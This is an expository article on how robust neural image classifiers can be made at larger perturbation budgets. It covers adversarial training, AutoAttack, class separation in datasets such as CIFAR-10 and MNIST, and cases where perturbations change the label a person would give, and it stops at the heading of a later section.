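# Robust Image Classification at Larger Perturbation Budgets: What Neural Networks Can Achieve

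## What a perturbation budget is and what "achievable" can mean

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "ship". The most accurate ones are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. These networks label ordinary photographs very well, but someone who knows a network's weights can usually make it mislabel a photograph with a change too faint to notice. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. They try to build robust classifiers, which stay correct under every change up to a stated size, called the perturbation budget, or ε. How large ε can be before robustness becomes unachievable is an open question.

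In the best-known case, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two photographs look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection, changed its answer from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%. These figures come from the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture.

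Goodfellow and colleagues explain this as follows. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative increases the sum by εmn. Each pixel value changes by only ε regardless of image size, but the change to the sum grows with n, which is many thousands for a photograph.

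### Budgets, norms and accuracy

Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these values by 255 and write budgets on the resulting scale from 0 to 1. A budget also needs a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The most common budget, 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, lets the attacker change each colour value in an image by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the full range. A stored value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Researchers usually test this budget on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, with separate values for red, green and blue, so the attacker can change 3,072 values at once.

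An ℓ2 budget instead limits the combined size of the changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. With a budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker can change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each. Budgets in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are therefore not directly comparable. A change that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on every value has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. For this reason, in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) treats norm and radius as part of the definition of robustness, and adds that neither norm is a perfect model of human perception.

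Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the budget includes leaving the image unchanged. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call robust accuracy "astuteness" to distinguish it from merely giving an image the same label under every perturbation. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "frog" always gives the same label, but its robust accuracy is only about 10%.

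### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label little probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this goal with a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

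Here x is an image, y its label, θ the weights, δ the perturbation and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. Adversarial training tries to solve both problems together.

For a network of realistic size nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use typical settings for a budget of 8/255:

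1. Start from the image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which a small change to that value would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by 2/255 in its own direction. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, not its size.
4. Project: wherever a value now lies more than 8/255 from the original, set it back to the limit.
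5. Return to the gradient computation, for ten rounds in total.

The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image. A value can cross its whole permitted range in eight moves of 2/255, so ten rounds leave some room for changes of direction. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this procedure takes roughly nine times the computation of an ordinary training step.

A single large step would take far less computation, and Goodfellow and colleagues had used that method. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets a network can learn to resist the narrow set of images that one-step attacks produce and still have no resistance to PGD. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around a handful of images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. This is decent evidence that PGD gets about as far as gradient-based search can. As they acknowledge,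 it does not rule out an image with a much higher loss that such a search would not find.

### What attacks and certificates can measure

The same gap affects testing. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on it.

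An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the network's answer. If it finds one, the network is not robust on that image. If it finds none, the tester cannot tell whether the image is safe or the search was too weak. Counting every such image as a success can therefore overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it. The size of the error depends on how thorough the search is. Mądry and colleagues' network for MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, scored 95.6% against a one-step attack, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points, all at the same budget.

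A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's correct answer on a given image, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that have one. Proof methods rely on cautious bounds, so they fail on some images that are safe, and certified accuracy can be lower than the true robust accuracy but not higher. Sometimes it is close to the accuracy measured under attack. For one MNIST network trained for certification, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports 93.96% accuracy under attack and 93.32% certified accuracy at a budget of 0.3, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. Without such training, certified accuracy is often far below the true value.

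Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, now the standard test of robustness. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One raises the usual loss, and the other raises a loss based on the margin between the correct class and a wrong one. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

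The variety of attacks matters because a single attack can fail for numerical reasons. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and PGD can't use it to find a perturbation. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD with that loss left 79.67% of the images correctly classified, compared with 41.16% when it used a margin-based loss. Across 49 published networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13 of them. One defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

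According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench, the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind. It excludes networks on which standard attacks are known to work poorly, such as those with random components. For its three leading CIFAR-10 entries at the time of the paper, the best other evaluations lowered AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy by at most 0.06 points. The estimate therefore looks stable for conventional adversarially trained networks, though a new attack could still lower it.

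### Customary budgets and larger ones

| Dataset | Customary ℓ∞ budget | Customary ℓ2 budget | "Larger" in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3, sometimes 0.1 | – | above 0.3, below 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8/255 | 0.5 | 16/255 to 32/255 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | – | above 8/255 |
| ImageNet (full-size photographs) | 4/255 | 3 | above 4/255 |

These figures are conventions, and they vary between papers. Croce and colleagues say they take their thresholds from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label "should stay the same" within the budget. Yang and colleagues list 0.1 as typical for MNIST, a third of Mądry and colleagues' value, and 0.005, little more than one step, for a reduced version of ImageNet. *SORA* (2026), a paper on cheaper adversarial training, uses 8/255 because previous work did, but drops to 3/255 for a set of greyscale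 tissue images to avoid distorting them too much. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for its medical data and checks whether 8/255 would change the conclusions.

MNIST tolerates a budget nearly ten times that of CIFAR-10 because its pixels carry so little information. Each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink", as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, and people can easily read the digits through heavy noise. The budget still has a hard ceiling of 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at that budget an attacker can move every pixel to 0.5, which turns any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) mostly studies budgets between 0.3 and 0.5.

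The same ceiling, about 128/255, applies to colour photographs but hardly matters there, because pictures become ambiguous at much smaller budgets. For CIFAR-10, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, call 8/255 a low budget and 16/255 a moderate one, at which some attacked images look unchanged and others look partly like another class. They judge that attacks at 32/255 change the human label so often that robustness has no practical relevance, though Shaeiri and colleagues train at that budget. For SVHN, Yang and colleagues list the same customary budget as for CIFAR-10, about 8/255, and "larger" means anything above it.

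### The puzzle, and four questions inside it

Yang and colleagues measured how far apart images of different classes lie in four standard datasets. Leaving out a few duplicates and badly noisy images, the distance was always at least three times the budget they took as typical. Two images come into conflict only when the distance between them is at most twice the budget, since the attacker can move each one towards the other. The distances between these images therefore allow a classifier to be right everywhere within the typical budget, and within some larger budgets too. Trained networks fall far short of this. Ordinary networks label almost every clean CIFAR-10 image correctly, but the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached only 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at publication.

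Whether more is "achievable" depends on what the word means. It can mean that the true label survives the perturbation, so that people would still call a perturbed frog a frog. Using the customary budgets assumes this, but the assumption needs testing, even at 8/255.

A separate question is whether any classifier could give the required answers. If people's labels stayed the same under every permitted perturbation, such a classifier would exist, because the human labelling would be one. But one can also exist when people's labels change. Suppose an attacker can make a frog look like a deer, but no deer photograph in the dataset is close enough to the frog image to require a conflicting answer. A classifier that answers "frog" for every permitted perturbation of that image is scored as fully correct, even though people would call some of the perturbed images deer. High robust accuracy can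 therefore remain possible at budgets where it is no longer desirable.

What is achievable also depends on network size. Goodfellow and colleagues appeal to the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer can approximate any function as closely as desired, given enough units. The number of units needed may be impractically large, so the theorem doesn't establish that a network of feasible size can represent the robust classifier. Even if one can, training has to find that classifier from a limited set of images, and it has to work on new images too. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't guarantee this either.

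An experiment by Shaeiri and colleagues shows that a network can represent a far more robust classifier than the usual training finds. They trained a small network on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, starting from random weights, and the loss barely fell. Changing the architecture, the optimiser or the attack settings made no real difference. Then they took a network of the same design that had been adversarially trained at 0.3 and trained it at 0.4 for five more passes through the data. It scored 90% against a 200-step PGD attack. Like any result from an attack, that figure is an upper estimate, but it is far above chance. Anyone who had seen only the failed runs might well have concluded that robustness at 0.4 was impossible.

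## How far apart images of different classes are

Two images of different classes conflict when the distance between them is at most twice the budget, because an attacker can then turn both into the same image. The separation radius, r, is half the smallest distance between any two images of different classes. At budgets below r, no pair conflicts, and Yang and colleagues prove that some classifier has perfect robust accuracy on those images. The robustness ratio, ρ, is the budget divided by r, so conflicts begin when ρ reaches 1.

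### Distances in four datasets

Yang and colleagues measured these distances in the ℓ∞ norm for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes. For each training image and each test image, they used an exact search to find the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance for the training images and for the test images, with r calculated from the training images.

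| Dataset | Smallest train–train distance | Smallest test–train distance | Separation radius r | Customary budget | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) | 8/255 | 0.30 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) | 8/255 | 0.67 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) | 4/255 | 0.17 |

On CIFAR-10, the budget could more than triple before the perturbation regions of any two training images from different classes overlapped. ρ is 0.59 at a budget of 16/255 and exceeds 1 at 32/255, where it is 1.18. SVHN has much less room. Addepalli and colleagues use 12/255 as their larger budget there, which puts ρ almost exactly at 1.

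Yang and colleagues describe the separation as three to seven times the typical budget, but that figure uses the full distance between two images. Half that distance, r, is about 1.5 times the budget for SVHN, 3.4 times for CIFAR-10, and 3.7 times for MNIST at the smaller MNIST budget of 0.1 that they use.

Images of different MNIST digits are far apart because the ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel value that differs most. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) observe in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that turning one digit into another almost always means flipping at least one pixel from nearly black to nearly white. They also measured German traffic signs, where the smallest distance between images of different classes in a sample of 10,000 is only 0.07. That gives an r of about 9/255, barely above the customary budget for CIFAR-10.

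### One pair sets the radius

The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form 1.125 billion pairs with different labels, and r depends only on the closest pair. Most images are much farther than this from any image of another class. The average distance from a training image to its closest neighbour of another class is 0.479, more than twice the minimum.

A single labelling mistake can therefore reduce r to zero. One SVHN photograph appears twice in the training set, labelled once as "1" and once as "5", so the distance between the copies is zero and so is r. In the next closest pair, one image is labelled "5" and the other is clearly mislabelled as "1". Yang and colleagues left out these images, which they counted as three of the 73,257 examples, and the minimum distance rose to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet they ignored three duplicated photographs, each labelled once as a cat and once as a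 dog, and two very noisy images.

Leaving these out is reasonable because the errors are obvious, but it means the published radius depends on a judgement about which pairs to count.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that 831 training images in the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset are exact duplicates of validation images but have different labels. The smallest distance between a training image and a validation image of different classes is therefore zero.

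Many conflicts of this kind come from the class list. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, as are "sunglasses" and "sunglass", which both contain pictures of sunglasses. The "tiger cat" class, meant for striped domestic cats, also contains many tigers. A zero distance between an image labeled "laptop" and one labeled "notebook" doesn't measure how hard it is to see the object under perturbation.

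In *OCCAM*, Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan (2025) looked for duplicate images with conflicting labels in several datasets. They found none in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 images of CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), 4 among 40,000 images of Tiny ImageNet, and 8 among 40,000 images of ImageNet. They conclude that standard datasets are quite clean. The counts for the larger datasets are probably underestimates, because searching a subset can only find a duplicate if both copies are in it.

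The 831 duplicates, however, make up less than 0.1% of ImageNet's training set of over a million images, so a classifier could fail on all of them and barely lower its average accuracy. An r of zero therefore rules out only a perfect score on the whole collection.

On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, ρ is 1.09, so at least one pair of training images conflicts and no classifier can be right on all of them. Yet Shaeiri and colleagues' network scored 90% against PGD at that budget. The average MNIST training image is 0.990 from its closest neighbour of another class, and no test image conflicts with any training image until the budget reaches 0.406. The minimum distance doesn't give the number of conflicting pairs, which is needed to find the highest possible score at a given budget.

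### More images, smaller distances

The minimum can only fall as a dataset grows. Five times as many images make about 25 times as many pairs, and each new pair is another chance of a close match. Comparing Risse and colleagues' samples with the full training sets gives an idea of how quickly this happens:

| Dataset and norm | 10,000 images | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.27 | 0.212 (50,000 images) |
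| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 3.61 | 2.751 (50,000 images) |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.88 | 0.737 (60,000 images) |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 3.03 | 2.398 (60,000 images) |

The distances fall by between 16% and 24%. If every further fivefold increase in the number of images cut the CIFAR-10 distance in the ℓ∞ norm by about a fifth, r would fall to the usual 8/255 at roughly 100 to 300 million images. This is only a rough guide, because two points are far too few to establish a trend. Still, the figure of 27/255 clearly applies only to a particular set of 50,000 photographs. The radius for all possible photographs of frogs and deer is smaller, and nobody has measured it.

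Risse and colleagues estimate that a CIFAR-10 classifier must start trading accuracy for robustness at about 0.25. That figure, too, is the full distance between images of different classes, and conflicts begin at half that distance, which is about 34/255 for their sample and 27/255 for the full training set.

CIFAR-10's images come from a much larger collection, Tiny Images, which contains 79 million images of 32 by 32 pixels that Torralba, Fergus and Freeman gathered from the web. Their paper *80 million tiny images* measures how similar an image's closest neighbour becomes as the collection grows, using the correlation between pixel values with duplicates removed by hand. Neighbours kept getting closer up to 70 million images. At full size, about a third of images should have a neighbour with a correlation above 0.8.

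They also asked people whether pairs of images showed the same kind of thing. The probability of a "yes" rose quickly above a correlation of 0.8. Close neighbours in a very large collection therefore tend to belong to the same class, which should slow the fall in the distance between classes. The fall probably doesn't stop, because some of these pairs still belong to different classes. The labels in Tiny Images are too unreliable to measure r directly, because fewer than half of the images that search engines returned matched the search term.

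Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the underlying distribution of images. They think any images of different classes that lie very close together are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those test sets should still be possible. This argument seems right for benchmark scores, but it is weaker support for robustness on images that nobody has collected yet.

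### How much of the distance is due to class

As a control, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the minimum distance fell from 0.212 to 0.125. They take this as evidence that images of different classes are further apart than images of the same class.

With random labels, the average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to its closest neighbour with a different label was 0.476, compared with 0.479 for the true labels. A typical image is about as far from its nearest neighbour of any class as from its nearest neighbour of another class. Most of the measured distance therefore reflects how thinly 50,000 images fill a space of 3,072 dimensions, rather than differences between classes. Class matters more on MNIST, where random labels lowered the average from 0.990 to 0.902.

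Near-duplicates are a likely reason for the fall in the CIFAR-10 minimum. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found that 3.25% of CIFAR-10 test images have a near-duplicate in the training set or elsewhere in the test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) applies a stricter standard and finds about 8%. The training set presumably contains such pairs too. Both images in a pair normally have the same true label, so they don't affect r, but random labelling gives most pairs different labels. If this explanation is right, the control mainly confirms that CIFAR-10's labels are consistent.

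Barz and Denzler found these copies by comparing the features that a trained network computes for each image, and then checking the candidates by eye. They could not have relied on pixel distance alone, because many of the copies differ by a small shift, a stretch or a change of colour, which can alter many pixel values. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) likewise reports extremely similar images with a large ℓ2 distance between them. Pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look, but it is the right measure for deciding whether attacks on two images can produce the same image, because the budget limits pixel changes.

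### The objection from averages of neighbours

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, argue that half the smallest distance overstates how much perturbation a dataset can tolerate. Yang and colleagues compare each image with other single images. Kienitz and colleagues compare it with blends of them, in the ℓ2 norm:

1. Take an image and choose another class. Find the image's nearest neighbours in that class, as many as the image has values (3,072 for CIFAR-10).
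2. Consider every weighted average of these neighbours, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Together these averages form the neighbours' convex hull.
3. Find the average that lies closest to the original image. This is the image's projection onto the hull.
4. Record the distance, and repeat for every other class and every image. The smallest distance of all is R*.

There is a geometric reason for the number of neighbours. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can generally separate one point from d others. Once an attacker has pushed the image into the convex hull of its neighbours, no flat boundary can separate it from them, so the boundary has to bend if the image is to keep its label.

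| Dataset | Half the smallest distance (ℓ2) | R* (ℓ2) | R* as a share of the half-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 | 0.42 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.799 | 0.906 | 1.13 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 | 1.38 |

For the two simple greyscale datasets, R* is larger than the half-distance, so the objection doesn't apply. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, R* is less than half of the half-distance. Elsewhere in the paper, Kienitz and colleagues give a different half-distance (1.003) and R* (0.525) for SVHN, but R* is still well below the half-distance.

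The effect of a perturbation budget above R* depends on what the projected image shows. If it still shows the original object, a robust classifier exists but needs a more complex boundary. If it shows the other class or nothing recognisable, training the network to keep the original label amounts to training it on wrong labels. Kienitz and colleagues found that most of the CIFAR-10 projections closer than the half-distance were strongly blurred, with no clear object. They conclude that R* is the largest feasible budget for robust training.

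Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, gives some independent support for the visual finding. Yousefzadeh projected CIFAR-10 test images onto the convex hull of the whole training set, all classes included, and found that what this removed from each image was related to the object it showed. The difference between a test image and its closest single training image was usually unrelated to the object. Moving an image towards an average of many photographs therefore seems to be an efficient way to remove what makes it recognisable.

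### Whether R* is a limit

A two-dimensional example shows why robustness can remain possible when the budget exceeds R*. Suppose two deer are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a frog is at (0, 0.3). The frog is 1.04 from each deer, so the half-distance is 0.52. The hull of the two deer is the line segment between them, and the frog is only 0.3 from it. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can push the frog across that segment, so no straight boundary can keep the frog on one side and both deer on the other. But because the budget is less than the half-distance, the points the attacker can reach from the frog don't overlap with those reachable from either deer. A classifier that chooses the label of the closest original point is therefore right everywhere within the budget.

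Trained networks can also produce boundaries of this kind. Kienitz and colleagues tested thirteen published robust networks on the CIFAR-10 projections. The four they report in detail gave 79% to 94% of the projected images the same label as the original, compared with 50% to 62% for the same networks without robust training. Three of the four were also much less confident about these images than their non-robust versions, which seems appropriate because the images are blurry.

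The usual budgets don't fit the idea of a limit at R* either. CIFAR-10's usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is just below R*, but its usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, three times R*. Kienitz and colleagues calculate that changing 340 values by 8/255 is enough to exceed R*. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues' network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. A change larger than R* only enters the hull if it also points in the right direction, and most don't.

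R* has the same weakness as r because it is also a minimum over the whole dataset. Of the 450,000 combinations of a CIFAR-10 image and another class, only 132 have a projection closer than the half-distance, and these involve at most 0.3% of the training images. If spread evenly over all 3,072 values in an image, the changes needed would be between 3/255 and 6/255 per value. Changes that small are unlikely to blur a sharp photograph beyond recognition, so the original images probably had little detail.

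Kienitz and colleagues' training experiments don't settle the matter, because they added projected images to the training set instead of running adversarial training at budgets below and above R*. Adding the 132 closest projections to the full CIFAR-10 training set made no measurable difference. With smaller training sets, where these projections made up a larger share, clean accuracy fell but accuracy against a one-step attack rose.

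They then added 26,608 projections that lay closer to the original image than half the distance from that image to its nearest neighbour of another class. On CIFAR-10, adding these with their original labels lowered clean accuracy, while adding them with the label of the other class raised it. This suggests that many of the projections no longer belonged to the original class. On SVHN, both versions lowered accuracy. Effects on robustness to ordinary image damage were also mixed. With the original labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise rose from 52.1% to 60.0%, but accuracy on images with defocus blur fell from 69.1% to 64.7%.

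The objection is partly right, because some images lose their recognisable content well before they can conflict with an image of another class. This can happen without averaging neighbours. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) cites a finding that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people who label CIFAR-10 images, which is slightly below the 27/255 at which the first two training images conflict.

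## When a perturbation changes what people see

As the perturbation budget grows, an attacker can change some images enough that people see a different class. For example, a frog can be made to look like a deer. A robust classifier has to keep the original label on these images, so it is wrong by human standards.

### Two kinds of error

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example. In both, an attacker changes a correctly classified image by at most ε. In a sensitivity-based example, the usual kind, the classifier's prediction changes, and the definition assumes that people still see the original class. In an invariance-based example, people see a different class but the classifier's prediction stays the same.

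For an image x with label y, the smallest class-changing perturbation has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here O(x + Δ) is the label people give to the perturbed image, and ⊥ means they recognise no class. At budgets below ε*(x), no perturbation turns the image into another class. At budgets above ε*(x), a classifier can only be robust at x by making an invariance error.

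Changes that only make a picture unrecognisable don't count towards ε*(x). In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) turned CIFAR-10 photographs into coloured noise that a network still classified correctly with almost full confidence. These changes had an ℓ2 size of about 16, or 32 times the usual budget. If people can't recognise anything in such an image, it has no new label that the network should have predicted.

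A classifier can easily resist the usual attacks if invariance errors don't matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an MNIST classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Rounding removes most perturbations below 0.5. But it can also make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4, so the classifier must give both the same label.

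### Why one budget can't prevent both errors

The usual norms don't always match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. If a norm placed every image of x's class closer to x than any image of another class, a budget just below the distance to the nearest image of another class would cover the whole of x's class.

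Their general argument starts with x₂, the closest image to x that people put in another class, at distance ε*(x). If the norm and human judgement disagree around x, there is an image x₁ that is further from x than x₂ but still looks like the original class. A budget below ε*(x) doesn't cover x₁, so a classifier can be fully robust within the budget and still get x₁ wrong. A budget large enough to cover x₁ also covers x₂, so a classifier that is robust within it must get x₂ wrong.

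A classifier that agreed with people about every image would make neither error. The argument shows only that robustness within a fixed distance can't guarantee this agreement, and that it prevents agreement when the distance is greater than ε*(x).

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing a distance that matches human judgement, to replace the norm, is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every image correctly, because the closest example would always have the right label.

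### Handwritten digits

They tested the argument on MNIST, the only dataset on which networks had reached high robust accuracy at large budgets. Their automated ℓ∞ attack doesn't use a network at all:

1. Choose a different digit as the target, such as a 7 or a 4 for an image of a 1.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of the target digit slightly, which shouldn't change how people read them.
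3. Find the resulting image that is closest to the original.
4. Move every pixel of the original towards that image, by at most ε.

One of the researchers also edited 50 random test images by hand so that they seemed to show another digit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An edit counted as a successful attack if at least 70% of the people gave the image the same new label.

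| ℓ∞ budget | Labels changed by the automated attack | Labels changed by hand editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified digits. A separate attack, which changed as few pixels as possible, succeeded on 55% of images and altered about 26 pixels on average.

The 21% may be slightly too high for the 70% rule. In what appears to be the same experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues also give 21% in a table, but write in the text that people agreed on a new label for only 14 of the 100 images. The 21% may include every image whose most common answer changed.

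In another respect, all these percentages are minimums, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no class-changing perturbation exists. At 0.4, editing by hand worked more than twice as often as the automated attack. At 0.3, the two methods gave similar results, which suggests that changing a digit really is harder at that size.

At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, no two training images conflict, but people's labels change for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the images. At 0.4, a classifier that agreed with people about every image would have at most 12% robust accuracy on the 50 edited digits.

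Networks can score much higher on the ordinary test set by ignoring perturbations that change what people see. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. It agreed with people on only 60% of the automated examples (elsewhere the paper gives 63%) and on only 12% of the examples edited by hand, about the rate of random guessing. The proof of robustness is correct, and the network gave the original test label to 96% of the automated examples, but people no longer saw that digit in many of them.

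Other robust networks were also more likely than an undefended network to miss a change of digit. Among the automated examples that changed people's labels at a perturbation size of 0.4, the undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, compared with 16% for a network adversarially trained at 0.3. For examples at 0.3, the figures were 33% and 0%. These percentages come from only a few dozen images, but the same pattern appeared across a range of training budgets, including those below 0.1.

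Excessive robustness of this kind can carry over to new test images because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits that are nearly black and white. Ambiguous digits like the attacked ones may never appear in it, however large it grows. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset that has two classes, −1 and +1:

- The sign of the first feature determines the true class. This feature is always −½ or +½, so a change of more than ½ can alter the class.
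- The second feature is always −1 or +1 and has almost nothing to do with the class in the world at large. But whoever cleaned the dataset removed most of the exceptions, so within the dataset it matches the class with probability of about 1 − α/2, where α is small.

A classifier that uses only the second feature has a robust accuracy of about 1 − α/2 at a budget of 0.99, which is almost twice the change that can alter the true class. On MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be such a feature. In general, it is a weak indicator of whether a digit is an 8, but within the dataset it predicts 8s fairly well, even at a budget of 0.4.

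### CIFAR-10 at the customary budget

Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether a perturbation of 8/255 is already enough to change what people see in CIFAR-10 photographs. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, each labelled the perturbed versions of those images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the originals.

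On average, the people labelled about 64% of the perturbed images correctly. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would be right about all 7,371 images that the network had labelled correctly under attack. Their estimate was 90.46%, close to the plateau that the paper's scaling laws predict for networks.

That assumption is generous, since people would probably miss some of the 7,371. But the perturbations don't explain all the errors. Accuracy on the perturbed images was about 25% lower than on the originals. If this means percentage points, people also missed about 11% of the originals, and the perturbations account for only about 6.6 of the 9.5 points between the estimate and 100%. These images were difficult even before they were perturbed, since the network gets about 630 of them wrong without any attack.

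Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, about 280 images, the network and most labellers gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed no clear object. Only the images with a shared wrong answer fit the definition of ε*(x), so this attack changed the human label to another class for about 3% of the test set. About another 4% were too unclear to label reliably after the attack, though some may have been unclear before it.

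Leaving out all 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate to 96.46%. These images account for a little over a quarter of the network's failures at 8/255. In the other 1,902 failures, at least one labeller could still name the original class, so most of the failures have some other cause.

Three people from one research team are too few for precise estimates, and the number of invalid images depends on the rule for counting them. The results also may not apply to larger photographs, because many objects at 32 by 32 pixels are barely recognisable even before they are perturbed.

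The choice of network also matters, because attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that people find meaningful. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked only one such network, and they didn't look for perturbations that would fool people on the images it classified correctly. Searching directly for perturbations that fool people might turn up more of them.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, also describes an informal test in which he showed a lecture audience two CIFAR-100 images perturbed within 8/255. Most of the audience agreed with the network's wrong answers, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain, but they had only a short list of classes to choose from. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people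 and networks depends heavily on which images and answers the experimenters offer. When they controlled for these choices, agreement dropped to near chance.

### Larger photographs

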